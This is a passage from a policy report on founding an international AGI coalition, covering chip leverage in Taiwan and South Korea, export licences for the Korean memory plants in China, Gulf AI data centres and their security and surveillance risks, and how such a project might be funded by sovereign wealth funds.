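In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on trade terms that encourage companies to move chip production to the United States. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Washington would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent. A company building a chip factory in the United States could import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the separate national-security tariffs on chips. Once the factory was finished,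 the limit would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

The two unofficial offices signed a fuller trade agreement in February. Later that month the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the 15 per cent cap applied to, but the chip terms rest on a different law. Those terms amount to a supply contract between governments. Taiwan got better access to its largest chip market, but no promise of defence and no say in American AI policy.

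Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. In 2025, when its Arizona plan stood at $165 billion, TSMC estimated that about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would end up there. It has since added $100 billion to the plan, but it is also expanding in Taiwan.

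Moving chip production out of Taiwan insures the coalition against a blockade of the island, which admitting Taiwan could not do. It also gradually weakens Taiwan's bargaining position, because a threat to stop exports matters less to a country that can make the chips at home. Many Taiwanese also worry that it will make the island less safe. They call the chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that the world will protect an island whose factories it needs.

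Taiwan will keep some leverage even if the American plants grow as planned. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and sends them abroad later, and Taiwan has debated legal limits on how advanced the company's overseas factories can be. A factory in Arizona that stopped receiving new processes from Taiwan would keep running but fall behind within a few years.

Taiwan's claim to a seat in the coalition is stronger now than it is likely to be in the 2030s. Britain lost its leverage by sharing its atomic research before securing its rights, and Taiwan has already promised to invest. If it wants shares and a board seat in a future AGI project, it should ask for them while most advanced chip packaging is still done on the island.

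## South Korea, its memory chips and its factories in China

South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that TSMC packages with Nvidia's processors, so it holds a chokepoint almost as important as Taiwan's. It would be much easier to admit than Taiwan, because nearly every government recognises it, and the United States has had a defence treaty with it since 1953 and keeps about 28,500 troops there. But its two memory companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make a large share of their ordinary chips in China, in factories that depend on American equipment and on the tolerance of the Chinese government.

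### Why AI chips need HBM

A large language model's weights don't fit on the processor, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for each fragment of text it produces. If a chip's memory holds 100 gigabytes of weights and can deliver 8 terabytes a second, the chip can read all the weights 80 times a second. This limits a single user to roughly 80 fragments a second, however fast the processor is. Operators partly compensate by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, but every open conversation takes up memory too.

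HBM makers stack thin layers of DRAM, run thousands of vertical connections through them and put the stack beside the processor. A bottom layer, the base die, connects the stack to the processor. In Samsung's version of the newest generation, HBM4, each connection carries 11.7 gigabits a second, compared with at most 9.6 in the previous generation, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). HBM4 also doubles the number of data connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. One stack can therefore deliver about 3 terabytes a second, up from 1.2. Matching that would take nearly 60 ordinary server memory modules.

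### Three suppliers and a long shortage

SK Hynix's lead in HBM is shrinking. Its share of HBM revenue fell from 64 per cent to 50 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's more than doubled to 33 per cent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The broker Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The estimate is rough because Bernstein derived it from regional export statistics. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 per cent of global HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39 per cent. The coalition has little reason to care which company leads, since together they keep about four-fifths of the market.

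The American firm Micron, the only other large supplier, is the obvious alternative for an American-led project. In June its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said it had shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4 and wanted its share of HBM to match its share of all DRAM, then about 22 per cent. Micron's biggest weakness is that it has far less production capacity than the Korean companies, according to 김 in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*. Two of the expansions Mehrotra described are in Taiwan and Singapore, so buying from Micron would not necessarily shorten the supply chain.

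Micron will also have little to spare. It has already sold more than 75 per cent of its 2027 output under contract, and Mehrotra expects supply in 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than in 2026, according to SBS's *마이크론, 2분기 D램 시장서 2위 SK하이닉스 '턱밑' 추격* (2026). SK Hynix has warned of shortages through 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix-owned Solidigm is plotting a new $45 billion flash memory factory*, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise by another 15 to 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026).

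So far, American companies have secured memory with money and long contracts. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that mentioned a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Samsung's entire output is about 650,000 to 700,000, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). The letters did not bind OpenAI to buy that much, but they show how much memory one customer can try to reserve without involving the South Korean government.

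The coalition also does not need to admit South Korea to keep HBM from China. Since December 2024, American export controls have covered HBM made abroad with American technology. The US rule of November 2026 that required licences for chips sent to Singapore also tightened the requirements for HBM made in countries such as South Korea, according to Segye Ilbo's *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*. Membership would help most in an emergency, when South Korea's government could use its export licences to send scarce memory to the project first. The government would have more reason to do this if it partly owned the project.

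### What Samsung and SK Hynix make in China

The Chinese plants make two kinds of memory. DRAM holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, so data centres use it for storage. TrendForce (2026) estimates that Samsung made 30 to 35 per cent of its NAND in China in 2025. The investment site Parameter puts the share above 40 per cent, so Parameter's estimate for SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi may also be too high. The wafer counts below come from the news aggregator Ground News.

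| Plant | Owner | Product | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 270,000 wafers a month, about a third of Samsung's NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | Roughly 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, through its American subsidiary Solidigm | NAND | 100,000 wafers a month |

Both companies make their HBM in South Korea, so China could not take control of HBM production by seizing their plants in China, but it could still disrupt the supply. SK Hynix had 29 per cent of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times. If Parameter is right about Wuxi, the plant there may make about a tenth of the world's DRAM. Factories can switch between HBM and ordinary DRAM. When SK Hynix struggled to get customers to approve its HBM4 in 2026, it moved some capacity to ordinary memory, as 권 reports. If it lost Wuxi, it might do the same to keep supplying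 customers who buy ordinary memory.

China is also a large customer, buying about a third of South Korea's chip exports in 2024, down from about 40 per cent in 2020. Many of those chips went into phones and computers that Chinese factories then sold abroad. Samsung also makes processors for Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. After the November rule, it halted some of these shipments while it waited for American licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

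### A licence that expires every December

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the Korean-owned plants there temporary waivers. In 2023 it replaced these with validated end-user status, a standing permission to import approved equipment. The Trump administration cancelled that status in August 2025, effective at the end of the year. Without another authorisation, the companies would have had to stop sending chipmaking equipment to the plants, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

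On 30 December, Washington granted Samsung and SK hynix equipment licences for their factories in China, valid for 2026 only. The companies have to tell Washington in advance what equipment they want, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). The licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity, according to Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

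Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are nevertheless spending more on their Chinese NAND plants and upgrading existing lines. In Xi'an, Samsung plans to move from chips with 128 layers of memory cells to chips with 236. It is unclear how this fits with the licence terms. Samsung may be using machines it imported earlier or bought from suppliers outside the United States.

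SK Hynix has tried to bargain for US permission to expand its plant in Dalian, China. Its subsidiary Solidigm is considering two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, costing about $45 billion, and wants to pay for them partly by equipping empty factory space in Dalian. Solidigm executives met US Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Kessler, who runs American export controls, would not allow American equipment to be used to upgrade or expand the Dalian plant, though the department had not formally refused a licence, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The two sides were also still negotiating the 2027 licence for maintaining the plant.

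Congress may tighten the rules further. The MATCH Act, a bill that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence act, would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment for China. Allies would have eight months to comply, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The draft exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned plants, which could cover all three Korean sites. But The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) points out that the draft leaves unclear whether repairs, calibration and software updates are also exempt.

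The bill could also help the Korean companies. Some analysts expect it to slow the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026).

### How China punished South Korea over THAAD

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, to protect itself against North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory. In 2017 Chinese travel agencies followed official instructions to stop selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by nearly half that year. Chinese inspectors also closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, citing fire-safety violations. Lotte, a Korean conglomerate, had provided a golf course for the THAAD site.

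The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated in May 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won that year, about $7.5 billion or 0.5 per cent of GDP. It put China's loss at 1.1 trillion won. The original THAAD battery stayed in place, but the pressure eased in October after South Korea said it was not considering deploying more, joining an American missile-defence network or forming a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

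China did not target Korean memory chips in 2017, and South Korea sold it more of them that year than in 2016. Chinese electronics factories needed the chips and had nowhere else to buy enough of them. This protection is weakening as the Chinese memory maker CXMT grows. CXMT is planning a second factory in Beijing that should raise its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's, according to Herald Business. In a dispute over an AGI project in the 2030s, China could perhaps punish the Korean memory companies with much less harm to itself.

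### The know-how that went to CXMT

CXMT acquired some of its technology legally. In December 2019 it licensed a large set of DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German company, as SemiAnalysis explains. It also hired engineers from Samsung.

In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager, identified in the Korean press only as Kim, to seven years in prison for passing Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM technology to CXMT, the Chinese company he had joined in 2016. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over related transfers and alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand.

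South Korea prosecutes such cases, but CXMT had been selling DRAM for years by the time of the verdict against Kim. Taiwan's prosecutors acted within weeks in the TSMC case. Faster enforcement would make South Korea a safer member, although no licensing system can stop an engineer from remembering how a process works. Making HBM takes much the same skills as making DRAM, and HBM is the part of the AI supply chain where China is furthest behind South Korea.

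### What Seoul wants in return

President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025 promising to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. That August the government chose five company-led teams to develop domestic models with publicly funded chips and data. It planned to drop the weakest in successive rounds and wanted the winners to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models.

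South Korea is short of AI computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that it had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, and its data centres take a long time to build. Nvidia has promised to prioritise supplying 260,000 of its latest processors to the government and major companies. That would be more than three times the number of H100-equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues counted in clusters across the G7 outside the United States, even before counting the newer chips' greater speed. South Korea makes the memory but has to buy it back inside American processors, so it has an interest in a guaranteed supply of them.

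South Korea also wants stable trade terms. In November 2025 it agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, and Washington set a general tariff of 15 per cent on Korean goods. South Korea is to invest the other $200 billion in cash, with no more than $20 billion due in any year. Washington also promised terms on chips no worse than those it might later give a country with at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan.

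South Korea has tried to avoid a break with China. It sent a vice-minister to the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. In July it declined to send senior officials to China's main AI conference but helped eight Korean companies exhibit there, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*.

The United States could grant most of what Seoul is asking for without offering it a vote in the coalition. But a company that promises processors can change its plans, and a later administration can revoke a licence, as Samsung and SK Hynix have learnt. A founder's rights under Forethought's treaty would be much harder to take away.

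### Why the proposals include South Korea anyway

The main proposals would admit South Korea either because of its chip industry or because it is a democracy, and its companies' production in Xi'an does not affect either reason.

Most of the danger from the plants is also commercial, since they make memory and would hold no model weights. China could threaten them to influence how South Korea votes, but under Forethought's rules China would need to win over three other founders to block a major decision. Refusing South Korea a seat would leave its companies just as exposed to China and give its government less reason to side with the coalition in a dispute.

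South Korea's recent history is a better reason to be cautious about giving any one government control of the weights. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Lawmakers voted to end it within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. The court credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. A president with capable AI might have depended less on them. Still, South Korea's parliament and courts stopped Yoon, and few of the other proposed founders have faced such a test in recent decades.

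### Terms for the Chinese plants

The yearly licence fits poorly with Forethought's design. MacAskill wants the smaller founders to restrain the United States, but South Korea could hardly vote against Washington if its two largest chip companies needed new American licences soon afterwards. A licence lasting five years or more would make its vote more independent. The licence could cover repairs, spare parts and replacement machines of the same generation, and specify in advance which breaches would end it.

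In return, South Korea could promise that its companies would never make HBM or their newest DRAM in China, and let inspectors compare the machines in each plant with the approved list. Staff who worked on the project's weights or data centres should have no role in running the Chinese plants. South Korea could also require engineers with knowledge of HBM to report job offers from foreign chipmakers, though it would be hard to stop someone determined to leave.

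The coalition should treat expansion and maintenance differently. Kessler has a good argument against filling the empty space in Dalian, because the machines would remain in China if relations broke down, and SK Hynix can survive without them. A ban on servicing would do far more damage. Chip plants need constant repair and calibration, so a ban would probably force the existing lines to close within a few years, during a memory shortage. If the MATCH Act passes, Congress should state clearly that the exemption covers servicing.

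South Korea is also more likely to accept restrictions if Washington follows similar ones. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, though it is unclear how many shipped. They included Nvidia's H200, which contains HBM. Chinese state media already exploit South Korean resentment. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) recounts that after the dispute over Dalian became public, Global Times accused Washington of "putting its geopolitical objectives ahead of South Korean companies' commercial interests". Lee does not endorse Beijing's motives but also sees reason for concern in how American policy has treated the companies.

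The treaty should also specify who pays if China retaliates. In 2017 Lotte and the Korean tourist industry bore most of the cost of hosting THAAD, an American system. Members could agree to share such losses and to buy goods that China refused, up to a fixed limit. Losses on the scale of the THAAD dispute, $7.5 billion, would be about 1 per cent of what the biggest American technology companies were on course to spend on compute in 2026.

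## The Gulf monarchies as hosts of AI data centres

The Gulf monarchies can connect a data centre to power sooner than most countries, and they have state money to help pay for it. Unlike Taiwan and South Korea, they make none of the AI chip parts that few others can make. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in hosting data centres, followed by Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Ruling families govern all three, and none has a parliament that could remove the ruler.

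### How G42 gave up Huawei

The UAE's main AI company is G42, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology firms. American officials feared that G42 would pass American technology to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company.

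By then G42 was already cutting its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China, and its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The companies also signed a security agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that required G42 to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft expects to have put $15.2 billion into the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026).

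Washington had tried this kind of pressure before and failed. It was reluctant to deliver F-35 fighters while the UAE's phone networks used Huawei equipment, and the UAE suspended the purchase talks in December 2021. G42 seems to have needed American chips more than the Emirati air force needed the F-35.

### Stargate UAE

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

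The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to run it, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*. Cabral (2026) reports in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that the UAE's AI minister puts the cost at more than $30 billion. Cabral applies that figure to the whole campus, while Reuters applies it to the first gigawatt. Reuters is more likely to be right, given what AI chips cost.

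Even the first phase in Abu Dhabi, of 200 megawatts, could hold nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, given that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 on slightly more power. The first phase would then have more computing power than Abecassis and colleagues counted in the whole G7 outside the United States.

### From case-by-case licences to a list of names

The United States released the chips in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that officials argued over such licences, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers.

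The department largely ended that argument in July 2026 by moving the UAE, which the Diffusion Rule had put in the middle group, into the group of countries with the easiest access to controlled American goods. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies that includes Microsoft and OpenAI can now receive AI chips there without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs one. Squire Patton Boggs point out that press reports of a licence-free UAE were wrong, since the department has to approve each recipient by name. A further rule in November kept these exemptions, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

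Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control bodies. When the department relaxed its controls for Australia and the United Kingdom, it cited their membership in all four. Its reasons for favouring the UAE include help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States and better Emirati trade controls, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If that influenced the decision, the UAE's promotion is weaker evidence that it guards technology well.

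The rule also gives the two Emirati companies until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" or reapply for approval. Its preamble does not explain what that requires. Moving to the United States would bring G42 more firmly under American law, but it would do little for security if Sheikh Tahnoun kept control.

### Humain and Qatar

Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance as G42, up to 35,000 GB300s, and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI.

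Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not share in the UAE's promotion. Chips for both countries still need licences, so Washington can slow or stop deliveries without changing any rule.

### What the safeguards cover

The table sets out the main safeguards for American chips in the UAE and how far anyone outside the deals can check them.

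| Risk | Stated safeguard | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 misuses the computers at Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle run the site | The two companies |
| Someone resells the chips | Only named recipients are exempt from licences | An American export control officer posted in the UAE |
| Chinese companies rent the chips | Large rentals need an American licence | Exporters, from the data centre's customer records |
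| Someone copies model weights | Whatever the companies and governments have agreed privately | Only the parties |

The November rule limits rentals by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 750 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. Forethought's plan would require permission at 10^27 operations, more than 300 times as many. A Chinese developer could not train a frontier model within the limit, but could run useful smaller experiments.

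Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks, including whether Chinese owners control a customer indirectly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company hiding behind intermediaries could rent a little computing power at each of several unconnected sites, perhaps without anyone adding up the total.

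Model weights are less well protected. OpenAI cannot serve customers from Abu Dhabi without putting usable weights there. According to Holland & Knight, the Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful unpublished weights, but the November rule removed that control. Microsoft faced the same problem in 2024, when Smith told Reuters that a later phase of the G42 deal might involve transferring weights and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre with restricted access. Microsoft also said it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Penalties might deter G42 from accepting a forbidden customer, but they could not recover weights that had already been copied.

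Even if the operator controls the computers, whoever builds and guards the data centre could still tamper with them. In Abu Dhabi, the man in charge of national security also controls the builder.

### What the Gulf's speed is worth

The financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for Carnegie gives the clearest estimate of what a Gulf site offers. They calculated the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre full of GB200 chips over a twelve-year life in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they averaged two cases, one in which the operator waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts with its own gas generators.

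The UAE came first. A data centre there takes 22 months to begin operating, against 24 in the United States, largely because officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI priority. The chips generate no revenue until they have power, and a year's delay would cost the American version of the data centre 5.5 per cent of its roughly $10 billion value.

Those figures ignore the war with Iran, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two scenarios.

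| | Construction delay | Rise in cost of everything except computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as share of capital cost | Value of a UAE site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | First, 3.5% above the US |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% below the US |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | Sixth, 7.8% below the US |

The UAE's lead was already small. An American project that sped up by nine months would overtake one in the UAE, and a 5 per cent rise in revenue would add more than twice as much value as moving the project from the United States to the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and they did not model Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

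The assumed cost of insurance may also be too low. By one cited estimate, $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times as much as before. If that price was for a year's cover, insuring a whole site would cost five times what the long-war scenario assumes, and the operator would probably have to bear much of the risk itself.

Stargate UAE has so far held up better than the scenarios suggest, although the other four gigawatts are a harder test. According to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, the first phase was nearly finished in October 2026, and an executive at a state AI company said work had never stopped. If the first phase opened by the end of the year, it would have taken about 19 months from its announcement and missed the third-quarter date Khaleej Times gave in June.

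### Iranian strikes and threats

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

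Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE has since been revising its plans. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials are also considering building some of the sites underground, adding interceptors against drones and missiles, and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would take. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

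Spreading the chips across several sites would prevent one attack from destroying them all. But it would lose part of the campus's appeal, because training a large model works best when the chips are close together and can exchange results constantly. There would also be more sites to guard against both theft and missiles.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States has spent heavily to bring chipmaking home from one dangerous region and should not send its next critical technology to another. They also argue against relying too much on the Gulf because data centres there cannot satisfy laws that require data to stay in another country, and are too far from Asian customers for services that need an instant response.

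The region's electricity is limited too. Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could eventually use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Despite these risks, the United States need not stay away from the Gulf states, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it should work with them. A coalition could tolerate losing a site that answers customers' requests if it had spare capacity elsewhere. Putting the only copy of an important training run within range of Iranian drones would be reckless.

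### Surveillance in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also say that Gulf governments want to use AI for surveillance and social control. They do not document this, but both the UAE and Saudi Arabia have a record of spying on critics.

In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to hack the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with spyware that an Israeli company sells to governments. Citizen Lab said the evidence pointed to the UAE government. Emirati courts sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison in 2018 and to another 15 in 2024. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign leaders. Three of the former intelligence staff later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges.

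Company records listed G42 as the only shareholder of ToTok, a popular messaging app. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed the UAE was using the app to spy on its users. One of ToTok's creators denied the accusation, but Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

Saudi authorities have prosecuted people with almost no audience. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his online posts, although his two accounts on X had ten followers between them. After an appeal, he received 30 years in prison instead. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent while at the company, where he had looked up information about the government's critics.

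Until now, surveillance has needed people to read messages and listen to calls. Language models can do much of this work cheaply, so a government could watch everyone as closely as it once watched a few hundred suspects. It would not need a frontier model, because freely downloadable models can already sort and summarise text. The UAE also has its own models, including Jais and K2 Think.

Who owns the computers therefore matters more than whether the state has a seat in a coalition. An American cloud company can refuse a police customer or close its account. But the July rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import AI chips without a licence and run them on their own premises, where no outside company would see what they were doing. American officials can still restrict particular uses, but they would first have to find out about them. If Washington wanted to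 reduce the risk of repression, it could require licences for the security services without changing the rules for commercial data centres.

### Would the Gulf turn to China?

The usual reply to all these objections is that refusing the Gulf states would drive them to Huawei. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, used this argument to defend the chip deals. Chinese suppliers would ask fewer questions about the treatment of dissidents, and Washington would lose the promises it won from G42.

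China could not currently supply chips at anywhere near that scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and would fall to 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Chinese developers also want those chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering Gulf buyers AI chips only in the low thousands, far too few for Stargate UAE.

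Sacks's argument is stronger for other technology. Huawei opened a cloud data centre in Riyadh in 2023, and Chinese firms can provide as many cameras, cloud services and free models as the Gulf wants. China may also have chips to spare in the 2030s. France is another alternative to the United States. It is planning a joint data-centre venture with the UAE worth more than $30 billion, with money from the Emirati fund MGX. The venture would probably need American chips too, but it could bring the UAE closer to the partnership of bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose.

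G42 broke with Huawei because Washington could withhold chips, which suggests that selling chips does give the United States influence. Washington would keep more of that influence by releasing chips in batches, each after an inspection, than by granting a standing exemption. A permanent seat in the coalition would preserve the least influence of the three.

### Hosting without a vote

The Gulf states are already getting much of what they want without joining a coalition. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services, while funds in the region reportedly discussed investing in the company.

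Forethought's plan would allow only founders to host the AGI project itself, which excludes the Gulf monarchies. The drafters should keep this rule. American companies can lease Gulf sites to run models for paying customers while the project trains its models elsewhere, and they could keep the newest weights out of the region until hardware can protect the weights from the people who control the building. The coalition would gain the electricity without giving the monarchies a kill switch or part of the encrypted weights.

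A host country without a vote in the coalition still has some power, because it can threaten to switch off the data centres on its territory. The Abu Dhabi campus at full size would equal about 17 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2025, or 5 per cent of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to need by 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that even the smaller share would make a threat to switch it off dangerous. A cap on the share of its computing power that a company may put in one country, like the Diffusion Rule's 7 per cent, would limit the damage from an Emirati threat or an Iranian missile strike.

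A founder would also help to decide which values the project trained into its models. The UAE could not impose its own values, but it could join three other founders in blocking a decision while the founding seats lasted. Amodei would admit less democratic states that rejected AI-powered repression. The UAE could begin to meet that standard by letting outside inspectors see how its security services use the chips they can now import freely.

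## Whether the project needs money from foreign state funds

The Gulf monarchies can offer an AI coalition money as well as land and electricity. State funds in the Gulf and Singapore already own shares in the leading American developers, and an AGI project might cost enough to need more of their money. The United States could pay for such a project without these funds, but a single company raising money in a bad year may find it hard to refuse their investment.

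### A trillion-dollar bill

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. This includes spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. In the third quarter the four companies spent 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

If current trends continue, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 16 months of the four companies' spending. In Forethought's plan, members invest in proportion to their equity. The tenth of the equity reserved for countries in good standing presumably brings in no money, so the other shareholders would have to cover that share of the cost. A $1 trillion budget would then divide as follows.

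| Shareholders | Equity | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $578 billion |
| The eight other founders | 15% | $167 billion, or about $21 billion each |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Nothing |
| Later buyers | 23% | $256 billion |

Foreign state funds could compete to provide the money in the last row, but so could companies. The money in the founders' row may be harder to raise, since $21 billion is roughly 8 per cent of New Zealand's yearly output. A small founder might have to take a smaller stake or borrow, and the treaty should stop it from pledging its shares to a foreign fund as security.

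Sovereign wealth funds held about $15 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the research firm Global SWF, so they could in theory buy all 23 points with less than 2 per cent of their assets. But they deliberately diversify, and much of their money is in property and private companies that take time to sell. Global SWF estimates that they put $66 billion into AI and digital businesses in 2025, which is a better guide to what they would pay. If the project attracted a third of that every year for five years, it would raise $110 billion, about a tenth of the bill.

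MacAskill would like the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. A $10 trillion run would cost two-thirds of the total assets of the world's sovereign wealth funds. Only governments that can tax and borrow on a huge scale could attempt it, and MacAskill thinks even $1 trillion might be politically difficult.

### What the funds already own

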